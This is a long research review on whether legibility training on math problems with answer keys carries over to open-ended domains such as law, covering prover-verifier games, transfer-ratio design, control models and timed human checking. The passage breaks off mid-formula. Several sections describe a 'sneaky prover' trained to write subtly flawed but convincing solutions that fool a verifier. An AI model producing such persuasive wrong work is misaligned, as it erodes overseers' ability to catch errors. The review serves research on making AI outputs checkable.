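# Testing whether legibility training on problems with known answers carries over to tasks without them

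## Legibility training on problems with known answers

Legibility training teaches a language model to write answers so that a reader can tell from them whether they are correct. Legibility differs from accuracy, since a model can write a correct solution that nobody can follow or a wrong one in clear, confident prose. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained a large model on grade-school mathematics, with a much smaller model scoring its solutions. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged those solutions more accurately.

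The math problems used in this training all had known answers. Legal analysis, medical advice and research plans mostly don't, and a mistake the reader misses does more harm there than in a school exercise. It therefore matters whether a model that has learned to write checkable mathematics will also write a checkable legal memo. No published experiment appears to have tested this from start to finish. Designing one requires knowing what the mathematics training consists of, especially where it relies on the known answers.

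Even in mathematics, results need to be understandable as well as correct. AI laboratories have recently produced many new results, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians have complained about papers that are "almost impenetrable to human minds".

### A clear solution and a flawed one

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of its own work, illustrates the method with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father?

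A clear solution takes two lines. Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45. A reader can check each line in a second or two.

During the training the model also wrote wrong solutions on purpose. An early one gets Shawna's age right but gives 5 × 9 as 36, which anyone who knows the times tables will catch. A later one has an error that is harder to catch. It calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the "five times" that applies to the father is also used to calculate Shawna's age. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept 75.

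Kirchner and colleagues consider outputs legible to people if people accept the correct ones and can't be fooled by incorrect ones that look similar. Legibility can't mean tidiness, because the solution that ends in 75 is as tidy as the one that ends in 45.

### Completeness and soundness

The formal version of this idea, checkability, comes from computational complexity theory. An interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak but trustworthy verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to neural networks. In one of its tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks there. An honest prover can always point to a plus sign if the image has one, but no coordinates will show the verifier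 a plus sign that isn't there.

Those two facts are instances of completeness and soundness. Kirchner and colleagues define them for written solutions as follows, where a verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness:** for every problem in the domain, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier scores it 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem in the domain and every prover from the same model family, the verifier scores any incorrect solution 0.

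No neural network or person meets either condition perfectly. In practice, the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions but few wrong solutions written under a limited amount of adversarial training.

Whether both conditions hold depends on the checker. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, another AI company, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean's checker can verify it, but no human could read it. Whether the conditions hold also depends on the domain. Even if both held perfectly on school mathematics, we could not infer anything about whether they hold on contracts.

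In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that this version of completeness mixes accuracy with checkability, since a model may get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the ones it gets right. They would require only that the verifier accept a solution whenever it is correct. Their objection has some force when testing in a new domain, where a model might become less accurate without its solutions becoming harder to check.

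Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that other researchers use "legibility" to mean different things. Some ask an AI judge whether a text is readable. Roytburg and colleagues give a weak model part of a stronger model's reasoning and test whether it can finish the problem. Among 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to score slightly lower on this measure (a correlation of −0.39). The pattern is loose. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also near the top for accuracy, came first. They scored only reasoning that had reached a correct answer, so their measure has no counterpart to soundness. It shows how much a text helps a weaker reader, but not whether that reader would notice a mistake.

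### A legible solution need not be a faithful one

A faithful account of a model's reasoning describes how the model reached its answer, which a legible solution doesn't have to do. A model might settle on 45 before writing anything and then produce the two multiplications, and the solution would be just as easy to check. A faithful account can also be impossible for readers to understand.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured separately whether a model relies on its written reasoning and whether that reasoning stands on its own. For the first, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and forced an answer each time. If the answer hardly changes after some point, the model wasn't using the text after that point. For the second, they deleted the answer from the reasoning, gave the reasoning to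 a second model, once with the question and once without, and compared the second model's answers. They then trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers only. The model relied less on its reasoning after training on 19 of the tasks, and the reasoning became less self-sufficient on 17.

The second measure is closer to legibility, but it is lenient. The researchers acknowledge that reasoning can score well on it even when necessary steps are missing. Readers need legibility to decide whether to accept an answer, but to know why the model gave it, they also need faithfulness, which prover-verifier training doesn't aim to improve.

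### What training for correctness alone does

Before training for legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same kind of model only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose a great deal, but its solutions got longer and it began solving each question in several ways in a single solution. Late in training, much of its writing was unintelligible even when the answer was right. Checkers working under a time limit became slower and less accurate.

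The Chinese company DeepSeek met a related problem at a much larger scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained on correctness and a simple format rule, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the successor model, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. However, the reward addresses only language mixing, so a wrong solution written entirely in English would still receive the full language reward.

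### The training, step by step

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard collection of grade-school word problems. They randomly split the problems in half, using one half to train the prover, the large model that writes solutions, and the other to train the verifier, the small model that scores them. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had already been lightly trained on mathematical text, including proofs written by people. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

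Each round begins with the verifier. The researchers sample solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, keeping equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, and a program compares each final answer with the key. The verifier then learns from pairs. Take a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem x, and let V be the verifier's score. Leaving out the averaging over problems, training minimises

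−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λV(x, z)²

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the correct solution's score pulls ahead of the incorrect one's. Only the gap matters there, so the scores for a problem could all drift upwards together at no cost. The second term, with its small weight λ, keeps them near zero.

The next step is to train the prover, a single model that plays one of two roles depending on its prompt. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. The sneaky prover is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded solutions more likely.

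The reward that worked best starts by subtracting the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem from each solution's score. A solution that scores below average gets −1, whatever its answer. A solution that scores above average gets its adjusted score if its correctness fits the role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't.

Suppose four solutions have adjusted scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the first and third are correct. In the helpful role, they earn rewards of 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. Although the second solution is wrong, it earns more than the third, which is correct but unconvincing. This departs from the theory behind the method, which requires any solution that fits its role to outrank any that doesn't. The researchers accepted this because training progressed better that way.

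They also tried a stricter reward, which gives the verifier's score only when a solution's correctness fits the role and a fixed penalty otherwise. It worked less well, probably because the two roles drifted into different styles, and a verifier that can identify the role from style can do well without learning anything about mathematics. Under the stricter reward, a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training, whereas under the preferred reward it was close to guessing by the last round.

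After the prover's turn, its new solutions go into the verifier's training data and the next round begins. Both models restart from their initial weights each round, and only the mixture of solutions changes. The verifier therefore trains to reject tricks that fooled it in the previous round.

The order of play has a theoretical basis. Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best move is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, because the verifier would adapt to any informative message. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the particular problem, the stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound ones. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for their own game, assuming that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models don't satisfy that assumption, and alternating the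 two kinds of training only approximates the game.

### Where the answer key comes in

The 2024 experiment used the answer key for more than marking the final test. The table lists each use and what would happen at that point in a domain without a key.

| Step | Use of the key | Without a key |
|---|---|---|
| Building the verifier's data | Balances correct and incorrect solutions | The balance is unknown |
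| Training the verifier | Shows which solution in a pair should score higher | The comparison has no direction |
| Rewarding the prover | Decides whether a solution fits its role | The two roles earn the same reward |
| Ending a round early | Shows when wrong solutions score as high as correct ones | Nobody can tell that the verifier has failed |
| Tuning the data mixture | Shows whether the verifier is getting harder to fool | Tuning has no target |
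| Testing people | Supplies correct and incorrect solutions and marks the judgements | Experts have to grade the solutions |

Kirchner and colleagues ran one variant that comes close to removing a single row. They assigned the prover no role and used the verifier's score as its reward, so the answer key did not affect the reward. They still used the key to label the verifier's data and to end each round once the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool. Human checkers showed no significant improvement across rounds, but that finding comes from a small pilot with design flaws, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

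### Verifiers that were too small or too large

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's writing became incoherent. Given the problem about Shawna's father, the prover wrote many remarks about useful notations, switched from ages to money, and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

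A verifier as large as the prover failed differently: it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover ended up accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings in either case.

If the first explanation is right, the lower limit should depend on the task. A verifier strong enough for school arithmetic may be far too weak for a contract dispute, so a failure to train with it on contract disputes would be weak evidence about legibility training in general.

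### The legibility tax

The helpful prover ended up less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI said the helpful prover's gain was half that of correctness-only training, and Kim and Lee give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. The term adapts "performance tax", which *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) uses for any drop in performance relative to an unaligned baseline. Leike, a co-author of the 2024 experiment, thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

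The loss of accuracy from legibility training may be smaller than it appeared in the 2024 experiment, where a single text had to serve as both the model's working and its proof for the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem without any legibility constraint and another to turn the result into something legible.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, using Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model. A translator, built from the same base model, then rewrites the solver's solution for a verifier of about a fifth the size. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems the accuracies were:

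| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Almost no accuracy tax remains. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" when the two final answers match, which is much weaker than being faithful to how a model reasoned. The 22.3% also doesn't show how large the tax was at OpenAI, because Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game used different models, a different reinforcement learning method and a modified reward, and it stopped after four rounds. They add that their version gave the prover no room for rough working before the proof, which could itself account for much of the loss.

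Kim and Lee ran no test with people, so whether the translations are easier to check remains open. In one of their printed examples, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the helpful translation shows 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translation shows 3 × 42 = 126 and gives 126 as the answer. A hurried reader could easily prefer the sneaky one, because its answer follows from the line before. One example proves little, but this one is awkward for the method because it comes from the samples meant to show it working.

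The translator doesn't remove the need for an answer key either. Kim and Lee used one to reward the solver and to label the verifier's examples. They also gave the sneaky translator the true answer so that it could avoid that answer, and penalised the helpful translator for making a wrong solution convincing.

### One dataset

All of Kirchner and colleagues' results come from one set of problems, which they describe as relatively easy, with fairly standardised solutions. They wanted to extend the method to harder mathematics, coding and fuzzier material such as human preferences, and considered it fully general wherever the possible final answers form a finite set. They expected it to be less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They wrote that one approach in those cases would be to hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers generalises to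 other domains, but they did not study whether it does. Citing earlier work on strong models that learn from weaker ones, they expected that training on a diverse set of domains could lead to good generalisation from labelled domains to unlabelled ones.

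## What a claim of transfer asserts and which models must be compared

Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to other domains. That hope combines three, one for each way the new task can differ from the training problems. Suppose a model has learned to write checkable mathematics, and a client asks it whether a contract allows early termination. The subject has changed from mathematics to law, and the checker has changed from a small model to a person. The task may also have no single right answer, since two competent lawyers could reach different conclusions.

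### Three steps that can fail separately

The step from the trained problems to a new domain fails if the model has learned only how to lay out arithmetic. To test this step alone, researchers can use a hidden-label domain, such as multiple-choice law exams, where they use the answer key only to score the test. A small model could still act as the checker, so only the subject would change.

Legibility to a small verifier can fail to carry over to human checkers even when the subject stays the same. Kirchner and colleagues found it surprising that solutions more legible to a small model were also more legible to people, and their small pilot without prover roles weakly suggested that one can improve without the other. Success on school arithmetic also doesn't show that legibility will carry over from small models to people in law. Both can redo a multiplication, but they may go wrong at different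 points in a legal argument.

Tasks without one right answer raise another problem, because the training treats a solution as wrong only if its final answer is wrong. A treatment plan may be one of several acceptable plans, and a memo can reach a defensible conclusion while leaving out the strongest counterargument. Automated checks can't replace the missing answer key. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examined which properties a program can certify, such as whether code passes its tests or a citation leads to a real reference. Every field had some such properties, but outside code and mathematics they applied to few items. For example, most public comments on regulations cite no legal authority that a program could look up. Deeper checks built for law and journalism still covered less than a quarter of the items and predicted no better than chance.

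If an experiment changed the subject, the checker and the type of task at once and showed no gain, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

### No direct test so far

Searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that trains a model for legibility on problems with known answers and then measures how accurately people check its open-ended work in another domain. The searches could have missed a blog or forum post. Kim and Lee, who followed up the 2024 experiment most directly, trained and tested on the same kind of grade-school problem.

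*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest related study. A "speaker" model writes out its reasoning, the researchers cut it off a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and three "listener" models continue from each point. The speaker earns reward whenever a listener reaches the speaker's answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 1,250 questions from five reasoning tasks. Another model then rated the readability of its reasoning on four other benchmarks. The starting model's average readability score was about 93. Training with the listener reward alone raised it by 1.5 points, while training with a reward for correct answers alone lowered it by 2.1 points.

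This is modest evidence that something learned on one set of tasks makes reasoning easier to follow on others. It covers only part of the step to a new domain, since all four test benchmarks have answer keys. No people took part, and a readability rating doesn't show whether a reader would catch a mistake. The listener reward wouldn't necessarily help readers catch mistakes, because the speaker gets the same reward whether everyone agrees on a right answer or a wrong one.

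### The argument for transfer

Without a direct test, the case for transfer rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Legibility training teaches general writing habits, such as stating every step.
2. In other domains, those habits make errors easier to see.
3. Checkers in those domains can judge the steps they see.

One objection to the premise about habits is that the prover learns whatever raises one verifier's score on one kind of problem. That could be a habit of putting one calculation on each line, which has no equivalent in a legal memo. Whether anything general survives may also depend on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. A copy trained by reinforcement learning kept its score on an instruction-following test (69.2% before, 70.0% after), while two copies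 trained to imitate written solutions fell to about 42%. Prover-verifier training also uses reinforcement learning, so this result is mildly encouraging, although the scores measure accuracy rather than legibility. An inexpensive experiment could look for the habits directly. Raters who don't know which model wrote each memo would mark whether each conclusion rests on stated steps, and whether each step names the fact or rule behind it.

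Visible steps may not expose errors. A legal memo can set out six steps that each follow from the one before and still rest on a repealed statute. The most relevant evidence comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who scored 12 models on how much their reasoning helps a weaker model finish a problem, and then tested whether the score predicts how well a weak model can spot wrong reasoning. They planted wrong answers in the reasoning and had the small model Phi-3-Mini try to flag the faulty traces.

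On competition mathematics, checkers raised fewer false alarms on reasoning from higher-scoring models (scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of flagged traces that really were wrong) and caught more of the wrong traces (a correlation of 0.62 with the share flagged). On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, the link with fewer false alarms remained strong (0.82), but there was no reliable link with catches (−0.32). On graduate-level science questions, even the link with false alarms disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning. This pattern suggests that more legible reasoning can help a checker avoid false alarms without helping it catch more errors. But these are correlations across a dozen models, and nobody trained a model to be more legible. A stronger test would plant matching errors, including false facts and missing considerations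 as well as bad steps, in the outputs of a legibility-trained model and a control, and compare how many the checkers catch.

The premise about checkers may fail because they don't know enough. Roytburg and colleagues explain the science result by saying that a reader can't tell from a piece of reasoning whether its facts are true, and that the small models lacked those facts. Researchers could test this explanation by giving half the checkers reference material. If legibility training helped only the checkers with this material, the gain in legibility would have carried over, and the remaining obstacle would be the checkers' knowledge.

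### Measuring the gain

Let A(M, D) be the checking accuracy for model M in domain D, that is, the share of the model's outputs that checkers judge correctly when half the outputs are correct and half are incorrect. The even split matters. Without it, checkers who accepted everything would appear to improve whenever the model became more accurate. The gain in domain D from legibility training in domain S is then

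G(S → D) = A(model trained for legibility in S, D) − A(control, D)

and the transfer ratio is

R = G(S → D) / G(D → D)

The ratio R divides the gain from legibility training in another domain by the gain from legibility training in the test domain. Suppose people judge contract opinions with 60% accuracy when the opinions come from the control model, 66% when they come from a model trained for legibility on mathematics, and 72% when they come from one trained for legibility on contracts. The gains over the control are 6 and 12 points, so R is 0.5, meaning that training on mathematics produced half the gain of training on contracts.

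Small gains in the test domain make the ratio unstable. If each gain in the example could be off by 2 points either way, R lies between 4/14 and 8/10, or roughly 0.3 to 0.8. If training on contracts had raised accuracy only to 62%, R would be 3, and the same errors would allow anything from 4/4, which is 1, to 8/0, which is undefined.

This happens in practice. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained one model on the five original tasks and another on FOLIO, a set of logic questions. Both were trained with their full method, which combines the listener reward with separate training on correct answers, and both were then tested on FOLIO. The ratios in the last column follow from their results.

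| Measure on FOLIO | Starting model | Trained on other tasks | Trained on FOLIO | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 77.3% | 83.0% | 0.26 |
| How far answers depend on the full reasoning | 0.284 | 0.332 | 0.292 | 6.0 |
| How often the model admits that a hint changed its answer | 63.0% | 64.6% | 61.3% | −0.94 |

The 6.0 comes from dividing 0.048 by 0.008. The negative ratio is harder to interpret because opposite results could produce the same number. In this case, training elsewhere helped and training on FOLIO did harm.

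Huan and colleagues use a related "Transferability Index", which divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics, the training domain. It measures how much of a gain carries over, whereas R measures how close training elsewhere comes to training on the target task itself. The index is unstable for the same reason as R. Their reinforcement learning model, whose average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8, has an index of 79.6 for other reasoning tasks. One of the imitation-trained models reached only 32.3 in mathematics and has an index of 741.5. The indices differ this much even though both models improved by more than 50 points on the same planning benchmark, which accounts for most of their gains outside mathematics.

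Researchers should therefore always report the two gains, but report the ratio only when the gain in the test domain is clearly above zero. Whether it is can depend on which model is used as the control. By the end of the 2024 experiment, people found the helpful prover's solutions about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and easier than those of the model trained only for correctness. If the starting model were the control, the gain in mathematics itself would be close to zero, and the ratio would mean little.

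The ratio also requires a model trained in the test domain, and the known training method requires an answer key. For legal memos without an answer key, researchers can calculate only the difference in checking accuracy.

### The models to compare

Each comparison model tests a different explanation for a gain, or for the lack of one.

| Comparison model | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The starting model | The outputs were already this easy to check |
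| A model trained only for correctness | Any training on mathematics would have done the same |
| A model trained for legibility on scrambled labels | The procedure works even when the labels mean nothing |
| A model prompted to write clearly | An instruction would have been enough |
| A model trained for legibility in the test domain | The method doesn't work in this domain at all |

Beating the starting model and beating the correctness-only model support different claims. Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to check, so a legibility-trained model could beat the correctness-only model just by avoiding that damage. This would still be useful to a company that plans to train for correctness anyway. But researchers could claim that legibility training makes outputs easier to check than they were before only if the legibility-trained model also beat the starting model.

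The scrambled-label model is worth including because reinforcement learning has produced large gains from meaningless rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while rewards based on the true answers raised it by 29.1. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that even rewards for incorrect answers noticeably helped the same Qwen model.

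Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the training method amplifies habits the model already had, and another is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the role of existing abilities. It trained a model on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A language model has read many textbooks and may already be able to write in clear steps, so a meaningless reward could bring out that ability too.

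Researchers would build this control by keeping the same solutions and the same number of "correct" labels but shuffling which solutions carry them, both in the verifier's training and in the prover's reward. The verifier would still learn some accidental preference, and the prover might start producing nonsense, which would make the properly trained model look good by comparison. Several runs with different shuffles would show how often that happens.

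The prompted model should be the correctness-only model with only an instruction added. The researchers should choose the instruction's wording using only mathematics problems, because testing prompts on contracts would give the control help that the legibility-trained model never had. A rewrite that changes only the style is a related control.

The model trained in the test domain helps explain a failure. If it also does no better than the control, the cause may be the domain or a verifier too weak for it, and the result provides little evidence about transfer. This model should also get a comparable amount and variety of data. Sivakumaran and colleagues compared training on 1,000 FOLIO questions with training on 1,250 questions from five tasks, so the variety of the training data changed along with the domain.

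### Held out of training does not mean unseen

"Held out" means only that the domain was excluded from the legibility training. The model was already exposed to the domain in pretraining, since the enormous body of text used there almost certainly included contracts, court opinions and medical articles.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained six models with rewards for correct answers, each on 3,000 problems from a different domain, and tested every model on all six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily after training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved meaningfully only after training on the same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining data, in which mathematics,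 code and science are common and the other three are rarer.

If legibility behaves the same way, training on mathematics might improve contract opinions by drawing out a way of writing that the model learned from thousands of lawyers. Readers of those opinions would still benefit, but there would be little reason to expect a similar gain in a domain the model has hardly seen, such as one company's internal safety rules. Researchers could test this by including an unfamiliar domain, such as a small legal code written for an invented country.

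Models may also have memorized the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Test questions written after the model's training data ends would avoid memorization. Comparing models with the same pretraining also helps, because they start out having memorized the same questions, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold in an unfamiliar domain.

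### Varying the domain and the reward separately

Changing the training domain usually means changing the reward too, because conversation lacks the answer keys that mathematics has. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. In each run they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same learning algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web on many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a key, or from a reward model, which was trained on human preferences and scored the whole response without a key.

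| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

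The mathematics and code scores are accuracies. The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred the evaluated model's response over a reference model's.

The prompts and the reward both affected the preference scores but hardly affected accuracy in mathematics. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were mathematics and 12.7 when they were web questions. An experiment with only one set of prompts would have missed this interaction. A larger model showed the same overall pattern. With a different judge, chat training still led mathematics training with a verifier, but the lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

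A legibility experiment could copy this design by training four models from the same starting point, two on mathematics and two on contract questions with answer keys. In each pair, one model would be rewarded for correctness and the other for legibility, and people would check the outputs of all four in both domains. The table also shows that the starting model is too weak a control on its own, because mathematics training with a plain verifier raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9. If that training had included a legibility reward, researchers could easily have credited the reward with a gain that didn't require it.

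One combination is missing from the study, chat prompts with a verifier, because open-ended chat has no answer key.

Yin and colleagues' results don't show whether legibility transfers, because neither accuracy nor a judge's preference measures whether checkers can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. A judge can prefer a wrong answer that is confident and well organised.

### Transfer inside mathematics

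*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) reports a result that could easily be mistaken for evidence that legibility transfers. A small model repeatedly generated solutions to GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems that Kirchner and colleagues also used, and trained on the solutions that passed a filter. One filter kept every solution with the right final answer. A stricter filter also rechecked the arithmetic, looked for values that contradicted earlier ones, and rejected impossible quantities such as a fraction of a person.

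After five rounds of training with the stricter filter, the model's score on MATH-500, which it had not trained on, rose from 45.5% to 51.2%. With the answer-only filter it reached 46.2%, which is 25 fewer problems solved. Step checking may not explain the whole difference, since the model reached 48.0% with a filter that used no answer key and kept the most common answer. The improvement was largest in algebra and number theory and smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where checking arithmetic reveals less.

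Filtering for sound steps on easy problems helped the model solve harder ones. Both sets consist of mathematics problems with a definite answer, so this is a much shorter distance than from mathematics to law. The improvement also doesn't show whether anyone could check the model's solutions more accurately. Zhang did track the share of correct-answer solutions that passed every step check, which rose under the stricter filter. That measure is closer to checkability, but it leaves out wrong solutions and so can't show whether they became easier to catch.

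Even within mathematics, a problem's subject can be a poor guide to what will transfer. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, trained models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. For a probability problem solved by counting the same thing in two ways, the training example might be another probability problem or a combinatorics problem solved the same way. The shared method helped more in all 40 comparisons, across five base models. They measured problem-solving, and legibility may behave differently. But if it follows the same pattern, researchers choosing test domains would need to compare methods of reasoning as well as subjects. A contract question that a lawyer settles by ruling out cases one by one might then be closer to some of the mathematics than a medical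 question that requires weighing evidence.

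## Measuring how accurately people check outputs under a time limit

Checking accuracy, which is used to calculate the transfer ratio, depends on how long people have to check. With unlimited time, someone could ignore a garbled solution to the problem about Shawna's father, work out the answer of 45 independently and compare. Their judgement would be right, but it wouldn't depend on how clear the solution was. A time limit pushes people to rely on what the model wrote. It also resembles the situation of a reviewer who has more outputs than they have time to check.

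A limit has this effect only if solving the problem takes longer than reading the solution. Solving Shawna's problem or reading its solution takes a few seconds, so 45 seconds is plenty of time to solve it. Researchers can also collect judgements from people who see only the answer, to find out how much people rely on the written solution.

### The main test with people

Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions to grade-school test problems. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from the correctness-only model at an early and a late point in its training. For each model and problem, they used at most one correct and one incorrect solution. They assigned solutions at random but made sure each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each model.

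Contractors had 45 seconds per solution. They had to judge the whole solution, overlook clumsy language, and guess if time ran out. They could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. One sample task involves five animals whose weights are given relative to one another. The solution adds them up over several lines to reach 260 pounds, which is a lot of arithmetic to follow in 45 seconds, even with every step visible.

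The contractors made 15,983 judgements, or about 213 each. Nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited practice and tiredness, and nobody learned whether their judgements were right. The researchers left out four contractors whose accuracy they couldn't distinguish from guessing. They also left out about a third of the problems in each round because the 128 sampled solutions to each problem were either all correct or all incorrect.

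People could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, until these were as easy to judge as the starting model's. They made nearly twice as many errors with the correctness-only model's solutions, according to OpenAI, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong.

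The scoring could have exaggerated the harm from correctness-only training. Contractors judged the whole solution, but the answer key covers only the final answer. If the researchers scored judgements against the key, they marked contractors wrong for rejecting a solution that had a faulty step but a correct final answer. The correctness-only model's solutions tried several methods in a row, so they may have contained more faulty steps.

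### The earlier pilot

Before the main test, Kirchner and colleagues ran a pilot with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit. Only the pilot tested how well people judge the sneaky prover's solutions, because the incorrect solutions in the main test were ordinary mistakes by the other models. Contractors judged a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds, which the researchers took as a sign that the flaws had become subtler.

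The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so any change in how well they checked solutions would look like a change in the model. If they grew tired or bored, they would have missed more flaws in later rounds even if the flaws were no subtler. If they improved with practice, the flaws became subtler than the results suggest. The same problem affects the pilot's result for the prover trained without roles, whose solutions may have become clearer as the contractors grew more tired.

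The researchers suspected such effects too. Separate evidence suggests that the flaws became subtler. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, though the worst portion of each solution still scored very low. But these ratings don't measure whether people missed the flaws. Presenting solutions from all rounds in random order would spread practice and fatigue evenly across the rounds. Researchers can also record when in a session people made each judgement and check whether accuracy drifted.

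### Separating sensitivity from bias

Overall accuracy counts accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one as the same error. For a legal memo, accepting a wrong one is usually worse. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of incorrect outputs that checkers accept. If H is the share of correct outputs that they accept, then

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

Someone who accepts everything gets 50%, however many of the outputs are correct.

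Balanced accuracy still depends on how willing people are to accept an output. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this willingness from the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. It assumes that each output leaves the checker with an impression of how sound it is, that correct outputs leave stronger impressions on average, and that the checker accepts any output whose impression exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions left by correct and incorrect outputs, in standard deviations. Bias, c, describes where the threshold lies, and a negative value means that the checker leans towards accepting. The formulas are

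d′ = z(H) − z(F)

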